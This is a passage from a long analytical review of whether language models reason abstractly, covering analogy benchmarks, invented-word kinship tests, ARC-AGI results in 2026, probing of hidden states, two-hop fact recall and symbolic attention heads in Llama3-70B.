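The two results are compatible, because applying a step is easier than recognising one. To name the letter after t, a model can find t in the prompt and copy what follows, much as an induction head does. To solve the analogy, it must first recognise the change from t to n as a single step forward. GPT-4 could name the next letter, and its 10.8% score suggests that it was bad at recognising steps. But that score covers both single and double steps, forward and backward, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 recognised the single forward step in Lewis and Mitchell's puzzles.

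Difficulty with counting explains the failures on shuffled alphabets better than it explains the others. The digit puzzle 6 6 6, 9 9 9, 8 _ 8 involves no counting, and neither does the test that changes the order of two stories, so these tests are Lewis and Mitchell's best evidence for fragility, though they received less attention. But if GPT-4 had only memorised patterns from the ordinary alphabet, as Lewis and Mitchell suggest, a tool for looking up letter positions shouldn't have given it the rule. They answer that the code turns an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar number sequence. It does, but GPT-4 produced that translation itself, and Webb and colleagues point out that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms. GPT-4 seems to have had a rule that it could use only when the positions were in a convenient form.

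Models from the same period could also handle large surface changes. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024), people and models saw "horse" paired with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two, and had to find the symbols for "human". The number of symbols is the number of legs, and asterisks mark mammals, so the answer is two asterisks. The best model matched people in every condition of this experiment. But in a related experiment, changing the order of the examples or adding an irrelevant one lowered the models' performance more than people's.

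The models discussed above are now outdated. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six recent models on counting letters in real and made-up words. They were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a high reasoning setting. Without reasoning, they counted the letter w in "waspbewwy" correctly only 53% of the time. If counting was GPT-4's main problem, current reasoning models should solve shuffled alphabets without running code.

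Reasoning before answering also matters for very small models, as does the direction of the rule. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two small models solved most successor puzzles in the ordinary alphabet after seeing two examples. On the reverse rule, which replaces the first letter with the one before it, one model got the first letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

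### The same family in familiar and invented words

Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, ran a cleaner version of the test on current open models. Each of 500 problems describes a small family and asks how one person is related to another. One problem states that Julia is female, that Ben is a parent of Eric, and that Julia and Ben are siblings. The correct answer is that Julia is Eric's aunt. The other version first defines "nuk (x,y)" as "x is a parent of y" and "wug (x,y)" as "x and y are siblings", then states nuk (Ben,Eric) and wug (Julia,Ben). The question and answer stay the same, and the model doesn't have to guess what any word means.

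The researcher tested three models on a home computer's graphics card and a larger one, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, over the internet. They answered either at once or after writing up to 512 tokens of reasoning:

| Model | Familiar words, at once | Invented words, at once | Gap (points) | Familiar words, 512 tokens | Invented words, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 35.6 | 83.6% | 84.8% |
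| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 26.6 | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 12.0 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 5.4 | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Because each problem appears in both familiar and invented words, even the smallest gap, Qwen3.8-Max's, can be distinguished from chance. The model solved 32 problems only in familiar words and 5 only in invented ones. If the wording made no difference, each of these 37 problems would be equally likely to be solved in either version alone, and a split this uneven would happen less than once in 100,000 times.

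In one problem, Adam is male and married to Kevin, and Iris is Kevin's parent, so Adam is Iris's son-in-law. All four models gave this answer when the problem used familiar words. When it used invented words, three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin, and one answered "brother-in-law".

Two of the gaps support narrower conclusions than they seem to. Qwen3.8-27B often replied with a word that the test didn't accept, such as "sister", and did so more often with the invented vocabulary. Among its acceptable answers, 82.0% were right with familiar words and 57.3% with invented ones, though these percentages cover different sets of problems. The gap for Qwen3.8-Max comes almost entirely from problems involving great-aunts and great-uncles. On the other 434 problems, it got 428 right in one version and 422 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

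The gap nearly disappeared with enough reasoning, mostly because accuracy on the invented-word version rose. The comparison is imperfect for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B, because their immediate answers come from a later, stricter run. In the original run, where they could show some working even with reasoning off, their gaps were 32.4 and 15.4 points. With a budget of only 32 reasoning tokens, all four models did worse on the invented-word version than with reasoning off, perhaps because the limit interrupted their working.

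On a harder set of problems, listing the 15 possible answers cut Gemma 4 31B's gap between familiar and invented words from 35.6 points to 4.0. Qwen3.8-27B went from scoring 11.6 points higher with familiar words to scoring 9.8 points higher with invented ones. The list doesn't define invented words such as "wug" and "nuk", so part of the original difficulty was probably in producing the right kinship term at the end. Pashby is cautious about this explanation because adding the list changed the whole prompt.

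The invented version is also longer, and its facts may come in a different order, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole change in presentation, not of vocabulary alone. These models' success depended on how a problem was presented, but that doesn't show that they lack a general way of combining relations, because a model could mistranslate the invented words and then reason correctly about the mistranslation. Telling a translation failure from a reasoning failure requires examining the model's internals. None of the four models was among the strongest of late 2026, and the largest, Qwen3.8-Max, already did almost equally well on both versions.

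### ARC-AGI in 2026

The ARC puzzles on which GPT-4 scored 11.9% are now close to solved. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles all use coloured grids, but François Chollet designed each with its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. They therefore test something different from a shuffled alphabet, which changes the surface of a problem but keeps a known rule.

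Systems built for the ARC Prize competition have also caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% the year before, in results released on 4 December 2026. The winning systems run offline and adapt to each puzzle, so their scores are weaker evidence about language models in general than Claude Opus 5's score.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. People solved all 135 games, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* recounts, and every leading model scored below 1%. Scores then rose quickly:

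| 2026 | Model | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Standard | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |

These scores compare the number of actions a model needs with the number a human needs, and are not the share of games solved. The score for each level is (human actions / model's actions)², capped at 1, where the human is the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finished every level but needed about 3.6 times as many actions as that player on each would score 7.8%. Squaring makes improvement look more abrupt, because a model that goes from ten times the human number of actions to twice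 that number raises its score from 1% to 25%.

Scores also depend heavily on the test setup. In July the standard test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, while OpenAI's own setup kept it and summarised older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this change alone raised the score from 7.8% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the source of the 62.7% score, says the later standard setup lets a model keep notes. The 99.9% score comes from EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). A low score on the early test was therefore partly due to lost memory, as the low scores on shuffled alphabets were partly due to trouble counting.

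Outside help can also be limited to particular tasks. In a test with Duke University in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with software that people had written for it, and zero on an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, worked for any task, and Chollet accepted them as fair.

Together these results refute the 2023 verdict as a claim about language models in general. Models can now find rules that nobody has shown them. Their success may still depend on the type of game, and developers have been able to study ARC-AGI-3's format since March. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before its first move, yet scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. That lower score comes from a single game,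 and stronger models have appeared since. ARC's grids also leave out distant analogies between real-world concepts, which the new benchmark *ARCANA* (2026) is designed to test.

### What new mathematics adds

In July, the newsletter writer Alberto asked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* how a model that could work on Paul Erdős's unsolved math problems could do so badly at games that most people find easy. Two months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). Alberto hoped that AI might soon solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list,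 was found with AI.

The model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is much stronger evidence against memorisation than any benchmark score. A benchmark question has a known answer that may have leaked into the training text. Nobody had disproved the conjecture before, so no text could have contained a disproof, and decades of writing about the problem had treated the conjecture as probably true. Luck is also a poor explanation, because a model may guess a letter or a three-digit number, but a long proof fails if any essential step is wrong. The model may well have used techniques from existing papers, as mathematicians do, but it had to find a combination that no one had written down.

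None of this shows that wording doesn't affect the model's performance. Testing that requires comparing its success on two versions of the same problem, and a discovery involves only one version, in the mathematical language the model was trained on. The model also needs to find a proof only once, whereas the kinship test counts every failure. And a model working on a conjecture can reason at length and restate the problem. When Pashby's much weaker models could do this, the gap between wordings nearly disappeared. A model could disprove a conjecture after long reasoning and still do worse on "wug" than on "sibling" when it has to answer at once.

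Mathematics would be a good place to measure the effect. Researchers could take theorems with computer-checkable proofs, replace the technical terms with invented ones that they define, and give a model the same reasoning budget for both versions. The proof checker would accept any valid argument, so the model wouldn't lose points for choosing an unexpected rule. GPT-4 lost points that way when it swapped two letters that the researchers wanted sorted.

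## What can be read from a model's internal states

A wrong answer, such as calling Adam a husband instead of a son-in-law, doesn't show where a model went wrong, so researchers look at its hidden states. There they often find partial encoding: information about the right answer or relation that is incomplete, or that never affects the output. The term covers four situations, which mean different things for the claim that a model has a real but limited ability to reason:

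- Noisy encoding. The hidden states carry the relation on every kind of problem, but unreliably. A general method that makes mistakes would look like this, so the reasoning may be real and the limit one of reliability.
- Selective encoding. The signal is clear for some relations and weak for others. The model then has several narrow skills, and an honest claim has to name them.
- Unused encoding. The information is there, but the output doesn't depend on it. The model has one ingredient of the ability, and what that is worth depends on what blocks it. A habit of answering "yes" is a trivial obstacle, whereas a missing reasoning step is a real gap in competence.
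- Format-bound encoding. The signal appears, or leads to the right answer, only with certain symbols or layouts. This counts most directly against abstract reasoning, since an abstract rule should work whatever the symbols are.

### Where a model keeps the relation in an analogy

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how three open models (Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) complete analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They built 50,000 analogies from a database of related pairs, leaving out relations with several possible answers.

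The study filtered its analogies in two ways. A model had to complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is", so not knowing these facts can't explain its failures. The researchers also dropped any analogy that the model could complete without the first pair, since "1984 is to" may be enough to suggest Orwell. This left 1,733 to 2,600 analogies per model, and the models got 43% to 57% of them right. Their accuracy on unfiltered analogies would probably be higher, because the second filter removes only successes. The researchers then sampled 500 successes and 500 failures per model.

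An attention knockout experiment tested where the important information sits by stopping the last token from attending to one earlier position over about a fifth of the layers. Blocking "Persuasion" had little effect, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the mid-upper layers often changed the answer, so by then those positions hold the information used to produce it. When the model failed, the word "as" also had a strong influence, mainly in the early to middle layers.

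The researchers read the contents of these positions with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and uses the model's output to interpret it. The new prompt gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "Persuasion is to x", where the hidden state from "Jane Austen" replaced that of x. If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as encoded. A similar prompt tested for facts about Jane Austen herself. Those facts were present up to the mid-upper layers in both successes and failures. The relation was also present up to these layers in successes, but it was missing much more often in failures.

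The prompt names the other half of the pair, so the model could infer "author of" while writing the description, even if the hidden state contained only Jane Austen. For "1984", the prompt includes the right answer, George Orwell. This may inflate the scores, but it doesn't easily explain why they were lower when the model failed.

The failures may have contained harder first pairs, which would be a simpler explanation for part of that difference. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "Jane Austen" can't depend on "1984". If the relation is missing from that state, the problem started with the first pair.

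### Finding a relation and applying it

Lee and colleagues tested this by changing the first pair. For three relations ("author of", "composer of" and "official language of"), they took failed analogies and swapped in a first pair from a successful one. Where the model still failed, they copied the hidden state of the pair's second member, such as "Jane Austen", into the position of "as":

| | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
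|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed by a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| Remaining failures fixed by copying | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| Fixed in total | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

They conclude that models sometimes fail to extract the relation and sometimes fail to apply it to the new case. According to earlier psychological work they cite, people mainly struggle to find the relation and can then apply it fairly easily.

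The percentages probably overstate how often each cause is responsible. Any change of first pair would fix some failures by chance, so a fairer comparison would also have swapped in pairs from other failed analogies. In the copying experiment, the researchers tried every combination of source and destination layers, which makes 2,304 for the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, and reported the best one. They also reported no comparison with copying an unrelated hidden state.

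Still, the useful hidden states came from layers up to the middle of the network, and they helped most when copied into early layers. The information then went through many of the same layers again, so the model may have needed more processing after finding the relation, not just a clearer path for it.

### Stories with the same structure

Lee and colleagues tested chat versions of similar models on 360 questions about longer analogies. Each question has a source story, a target story with the same structure, and a distractor that shares nouns with the source. For instance, a story about missing a train but running into a dear friend has the same structure as one about getting injured but coming back stronger. A question counted as correct only if the model chose the target in both orders of the two options, so random guessing would score 25%. Llama-2-13B-chat got 42% right, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct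 55% and Gemma-2-9B-it 61%.

Probes trained to distinguish source–target pairs from source–distractor pairs averaged 82.9% accuracy in layers 20 to 30 of the Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence that the model encodes analogies, because the distractors share nouns with the source and the targets mostly don't. A probe could succeed just by detecting shared nouns, and a program that counts them might do as well without access to the model.

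Their other measure doesn't have this problem. Two tokens from different stories form a mutual match if each is the other's most similar token, judged by their hidden states. The alignment score is then

alignment = mutual matches / number of tokens in the shorter story

When the model answered correctly, the target scored higher than the distractor, most clearly in the middle layers, even though shared nouns should raise the distractor's score. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model answered incorrectly, the distractor scored higher in most layers. The measure therefore reflects more than shared words. It doesn't show that alignment causes the right answer, because some stories may be easier both to align and to answer.

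### Whether "emerging but limited" is right

Lee and colleagues summarise their results as "emerging but limited capabilities". "Limited" is well supported, since the models failed on about half of the filtered analogies despite having learned both facts. There is also good evidence that the successes reflect a real ability, because the filters ruled out the obvious shortcuts, and changing the first pair or the hidden states changed the answers.

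The word "emerging" has much less support. The study used one model size per family, so it can't show that smaller models lack the ability, which the 2022 definition requires. If the word only means "still developing", it describes models from 2023 and 2024. The relations tested were also familiar ones such as authorship, and recognising authorship and retrieving "Orwell" is less of an achievement than finding a rule the model has never seen.

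The failures are consistent with noisy encoding in the cases where a better first pair helped, and with unused encoding in the cases where copying helped. The experiments provide little evidence about format-bound encoding, because all the short analogies had the same sentence pattern.

For selective encoding there is a more direct comparison. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to sort word pairs into five classes: synonyms, antonyms, a word with a more general one (dog and animal), a word with a more specific one (dog and beagle), and unrelated words. There were 1,000 pairs of each kind, and no word appeared in both the training and the test set. At the best layer for each relation, accuracy was:

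| Relation | Pythia, 70 million parameters | GPT-2, 124 million | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| More specific word | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| More general word | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonyms | 49% | 54% | 74% |

Guessing would get 20%, so all four relations left some trace in even the smallest model, though the probe detected some better than others. The order was the same in all three models, which suggests that the differences aren't just noise. But part of the gap may come from cues other than the relation itself. "Beagle" is a rarer word than "animal", for example, and a probe could learn that when the second word in a pair is rare, it tends to be the more specific one. Diera and Scherp also changed hidden states to strengthen or remove a relation, but they measured only the effect on the probe's output and don't claim any effect on what the model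 writes.

### Right inside and wrong outside

Addition gives a cleaner test of unused encoding, because every sum has one right answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Google's Gemma 2 2B three-digit sums with totals below 1,000. They chose 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong, and trained probes on its hidden state at the equals sign. One set of probes was trained to predict the first digit the model would write, and another to predict the correct first digit.

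In the last layers, both sets were right more than 90% of the time. So the correct digit was usually recoverable even though the model wrote it in only half the cases. One of the successful probes was very simple. It projects the hidden state x onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, like a clock with ten hours:

digit = (10/2π) × angle of the point (w₁·x, w₂·x)

where training sets the vectors w₁ and w₂. A probe that tried to read the digit off a straight line failed.

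The probe could have learned to add, because the hidden state also contains the two numbers. Sun and colleagues checked an early layer, where a probe could recover each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If probes could do the addition, they should have predicted the correct total from this layer too. They did so reliably only from much later layers, which suggests that the model does much of the addition between those layers. Sun and colleagues think the model has partial, noisy information about the right answer rather than a clean copy, and that the probe decodes this information more accurately than the model's own output does.

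By comparing the two predictions, a probe could detect when the model was about to make a mistake. Probes trained on plain sums still detected errors in word problems with over 80% accuracy. Asking the model to redo the suspect steps corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps without making any correct steps wrong.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas had a model write out its reasoning on GSM8K problems, copied the hidden state of a single token from that text, and inserted it into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems when answering immediately and 84.6% with written reasoning. At least one copied state led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including most of those on which written reasoning had failed.

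The 99.5% is much less impressive than it sounds, because a case counted as a success if any one attempt worked. The researchers tried every token at about half the layers, so a 150-token solution would allow about 2,400 attempts. Random vectors of the same length also recovered the answer in 20.7% of the cases where a copied state had worked.

The copied states may have only prompted the model to start reasoning in writing and solve the problem afresh, without containing the solution themselves. States from verbs worked about three times as often as states from numbers being added or multiplied (41.8% against 13.2%), and states from early in the reasoning worked better than late ones. We would expect the opposite if the states carried the answer. But Mehrafarin and colleagues also found that copying succeeded much more often when the original reasoning was correct, so the states carry some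 information about the problem.

### Why 32% can be what chance predicts

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on planning problems, such as whether a given fact could ever become true. Both the model and a probe of its internal states classified each proposed answer as valid or invalid. The probes were right 66% of the time and the models 50%. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model wrong, which the researchers call externalization failure, meaning that the model had the right judgement but failed to express it.

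The 32% doesn't support that description. If the probe's verdicts and the model's had nothing to do with each other, the probe would be right and the model wrong in 0.66 × 0.50 = 33% of cases. The other combinations also come out almost exactly as chance predicts:

| | Observed | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 34% | 33% |
| Probe right, model wrong | 32% | 33% |
| Probe wrong, model right | 16% | 17% |
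| Both wrong | 18% | 17% |

The difference between 66% and 50% may still be evidence that the hidden states contain information the answers lack. On one task, predicting the result of an action, the probes reached 88%. But nothing in the table suggests that the hidden states contained a correct judgement when the model gave a particular wrong answer. This is consistent with a later experiment, in which the researchers gave a model a full list of the facts that could become true. The model then solved 12.2% of the problems where the probe had been right and the model wrong, and 14.3% of those where both had been wrong. That difference is well within chance, so whether the probe had been right didn't predict which problems the model would solve with the list.

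For some of these tasks, the ability seems mostly missing, not just hidden. In one, the model must name an action that can never become possible. The models judged suggested actions correctly 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and produced a correct answer themselves only 3% of the time.

### What a probe may be doing instead

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from information in the model's internal states. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, such as a random number from 1 to 5, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the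 control. Scores of 95% on the real task and 90% on the control are weak evidence that the model's internal states contain the information, while scores of 90% and 30% are much stronger evidence.

Control tasks detect memorisation, but they don't detect when a probe predicts the answer from clues in the text, because the text contains no clues to random labels. To check for this, researchers need a text-only baseline, which measures how well a classifier performs without the hidden states.

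In *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026), such a baseline outscored the probes on one task. The task was to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, like "health might be wounded" and "life might die". Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that all the true parallels were ranked first. Probes on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, while the model scored only 0.18 when asked directly. This gap may not reflect hidden knowledge, because parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a baseline that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The researchers had shuffled the phrases in the direct questions to remove this clue, so the probe and the model weren't doing the same task.

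On stories with the same moral, where distance does not help, the small models scored about 0.35 both when probed and when asked directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 when asked directly, so the small models' low scores were not a limit for language models in general.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports a null result that shows failed probes can also be hard to interpret. Google's Gemma-4-31B had to choose between two paths in a small puzzle, and Sion trained a probe to identify a point on the path the model didn't choose. Sion fixed the criteria in advance and ran the main test once. Across 293 pairs of puzzles, the probe was right on both puzzles in 2.0% of pairs, compared with 2.8% for random guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice. Probes trained on shuffled answers did as well as the real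 one.

This doesn't show that the model ignored the other path, because Sion later found that the same type of probe couldn't even identify names printed in the puzzle. A better probe found the right point in 69% of pairs, but a method that located the chosen point and picked the only alternative got 82%. So Sion built pairs of puzzles in which this elimination couldn't work. The new probe found what it should have in two checks, but identified the unchosen continuation only 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This failure is more informative than the first because the probe had been shown to work, but it covers only one kind of probe on one model.

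Even a probe that passes all these checks may find something the model doesn't use. Sion cites earlier work in which probes found properties that the models didn't need for their task.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Knowledge missing from a model's answers can often be found without reading its hidden states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored exactly 50%.

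The researchers then looked at the scores the model gives "yes" and "no" before it writes a word. The margin is the "yes" score minus the "no" score. Suppose it is about 4 for valid conclusions and 2 for invalid ones. Both margins are above zero, so the model always answers "yes", but a threshold of 3 would separate valid conclusions from invalid ones well.

The real margins behaved much like this. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model's margin had an AUC of 0.887, and a probe on its hidden states reached 0.964. But the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the threshold to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, cutting errors from 600 to about 228. The researchers chose the threshold on 29 types of argument and tested it on the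 thirtieth, repeating this for each type. Putting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well and needed no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the threshold. The examples moved the average margin close to zero, left the order of the conclusions largely unchanged, and brought accuracy to 81.4%. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than moving the threshold could achieve, so writing out the reasoning probably added something new.

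Of the kinds of unused encoding, this one best supports a claim of real ability, because the obstacle had little to do with logic. It also helps explain many claims of hidden knowledge. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's, so almost everything the probe found was already in the model's output scores. Studies that compare a probe only with the model's final answers, as Huang and colleagues did, can't distinguish hidden knowledge from a bias towards one answer.

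Villuri and colleagues also tested how much of the probe's score depended on logic. A probe still scored 0.817 without the premises, because many invalid conclusions were implausible on their own. But when the invalid conclusion used the same words in different roles, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. In these cases at least, the hidden states reflected whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

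They also built a task in which the conclusion alone doesn't show whether it is correct. An ant makes several moves on a grid, and the model has to say whether a stated final position is right. With two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587. With four to six moves, neither the probe (0.581) nor the margin (0.538) was far above guessing. So the method doesn't find hidden knowledge in every case, and the model seems not to have worked out the position at all on the longer paths.

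Changing the labels caused a failure that no threshold could fix. When the 4-billion-parameter version of the model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning that it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. The model still distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but attached the wrong letters to them. This was a failure of expression tied to the answer format, and a test that used only these labels would have suggested that the model systematically mistakes invalid conclusions for valid ones.

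### Facts that a model knows but can't combine

A deeper kind of unused encoding appears in two-hop questions, where a model must use one fact to find another. To answer "Who is the mother of the author of 1984?", it has to identify Orwell first and then his mother. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied such questions in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), using small transformers they trained from scratch so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data.

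The main model was trained on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities. It was also trained on two-hop questions, each combining two facts drawn from 95% of the set. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact came from the 95%. It failed if the second fact came from the 5%, even though it answered correctly when asked for that fact directly.

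Zhang and colleagues traced the failure by converting the hidden states at each layer into predictions of the next token, a technique called the logit lens. By layer 5 of 8, these predictions showed the intermediate entity, the equivalent of Orwell. They then replaced the hidden state for this entity with one for the same entity from a different fact. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer, so the state represented the entity in a form that didn't depend on how the model had reached it.

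The problem was in the upper layers. When the model recalls a single fact, its lower layers retrieve the fact and its upper layers mostly convert the result into an answer. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to retrieve the second fact, starting from a hidden state instead of a word. They had learned to do this only for facts that had appeared as the second fact in two-hop questions during training.

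The researchers tested this explanation by trying to repair the fault. Extra training of the upper layers on the neglected facts, presented as hidden states, greatly improved accuracy. So did a looped design, in which the model runs the same four layers twice. The layers that recall the first fact can then recall the second as well. The table shows the looped models' accuracy on new two-hop questions:

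| Model and data | Both facts practised | Only the first practised | Only the second practised | Neither practised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, made-up facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, made-up facts | 100% | 83% | 99% | 54% |
| GPT-style, real facts | 100% | 79% | 98% | 66% |
| Llama-style, real facts | 99% | 74% | 98% | 62% |

This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the part they suspected and most of the failures disappeared. It also fits the copying experiment by Lee and colleagues, where the model improved most when they sent a hidden state from the middle of the network back through the early layers. In both cases, the necessary information appeared only after the layers that could have used it.

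A model with this fault can combine facts, but only those it has practised combining. This limit applies when the model answers immediately. If it first writes "Orwell", its lower layers can use that word to recall the answer to the second question as usual.

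## Whether models use abstract representations

In the two-hop experiments, the researchers changed part of a model and looked at the effect on its answers. A probe can't provide this kind of evidence, because the model's output doesn't depend on the probe. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) points out that in such an intervention, the model itself acts as the decoder. If the answer changes in the way a hypothesis predicts, the later layers can use the information in the changed part, and probably do so normally.

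A representation is abstract if it stays the same when irrelevant features change. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, write this as

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T

where x is a prompt, f(x) is the model's internal vector for it, and T is a set of changes that keep the relation intact, such as translating a question about antonyms into French. The claim that a model uses abstract representations therefore has two parts: the vector must stay the same, and the answer must depend on it. The claim also depends on the choice of T, since a vector may survive a change of words but not a change of layout.

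### One word in two roles

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such a representation in Meta's Llama3-70B. The model saw two complete examples of a rule and the start of a third, as in this invented case:

cat dog cat; sun map sun; pen cup ?

The rule is ABA, so the answer is "pen". Under the other rule, ABB, the examples would be "cat dog dog" and "sun map map", and the answer would be "cup". The researchers drew the words at random, so associations between particular words couldn't help. A model that always repeated the first word would get half of the problems right, and Llama3-70B got 95%. Psychologists used rules of this kind in 1999 to test seven-month-old infants.

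To separate a word from its role, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts like this one:

| Rule | Examples | Start of the third | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cat dog cat; sun map sun | pen cup | pen |
| ABB | dog cat cat; map sun sun | cup pen | pen |

In both prompts the first example ends in "cat", but "cat" repeats the first word in one and the second word in the other. The researchers copied internal values at such positions from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If those values carried only the word, the copying should change nothing, because the word is the same. If they carried its role, the model should now apply ABB to "pen cup" and move towards "cup", which is the right answer to neither original prompt. The researchers measured this shift with the model's logits:

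effect = (logit of "cup" − logit of "pen") after copying − the same difference before copying

A small number of attention heads had a clear effect. A second kind of pair kept the rule but swapped the last two words, which picked out heads that carry the literal answer. Together the results suggest three stages:

1. **Words to variables.** In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" at the third word of an example attend to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on where that word stood in the example, not which word it was, so their output works like a label, A or B.
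2. **Induction over variables.** In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt attend to the last word of each example and predict which variable comes next.
3. **Variables back to words.** In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that fills this role in the unfinished example, here "pen".

The attention patterns fitted this account and were sharper in the second example than in the first. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different heads from the ordinary induction heads, which continue literal repetitions (the correlation between the two scores was 0.13).

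Yang and colleagues then switched off the heads with the largest effects, adding one head at a time, on 20 new prompts. For each of the three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to do similar damage. So the model depends on these heads for the task. The comparison is lenient, though, because heads with no effect on the task may have little effect on anything else. Removing heads that matter for a different task would better show whether the damage was specific to this one.

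The variables were not perfectly abstract. In a representational similarity analysis, the outputs of the first two types of attention head grouped mainly by the word's role but kept a little information about the word itself. Yang and colleagues suggest this might help explain why models reason better about some content than other content.

### How much two rules can show

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only match word patterns from their training text, because the words were arbitrary and copying a role changed the output in a direction that no copied word could explain.

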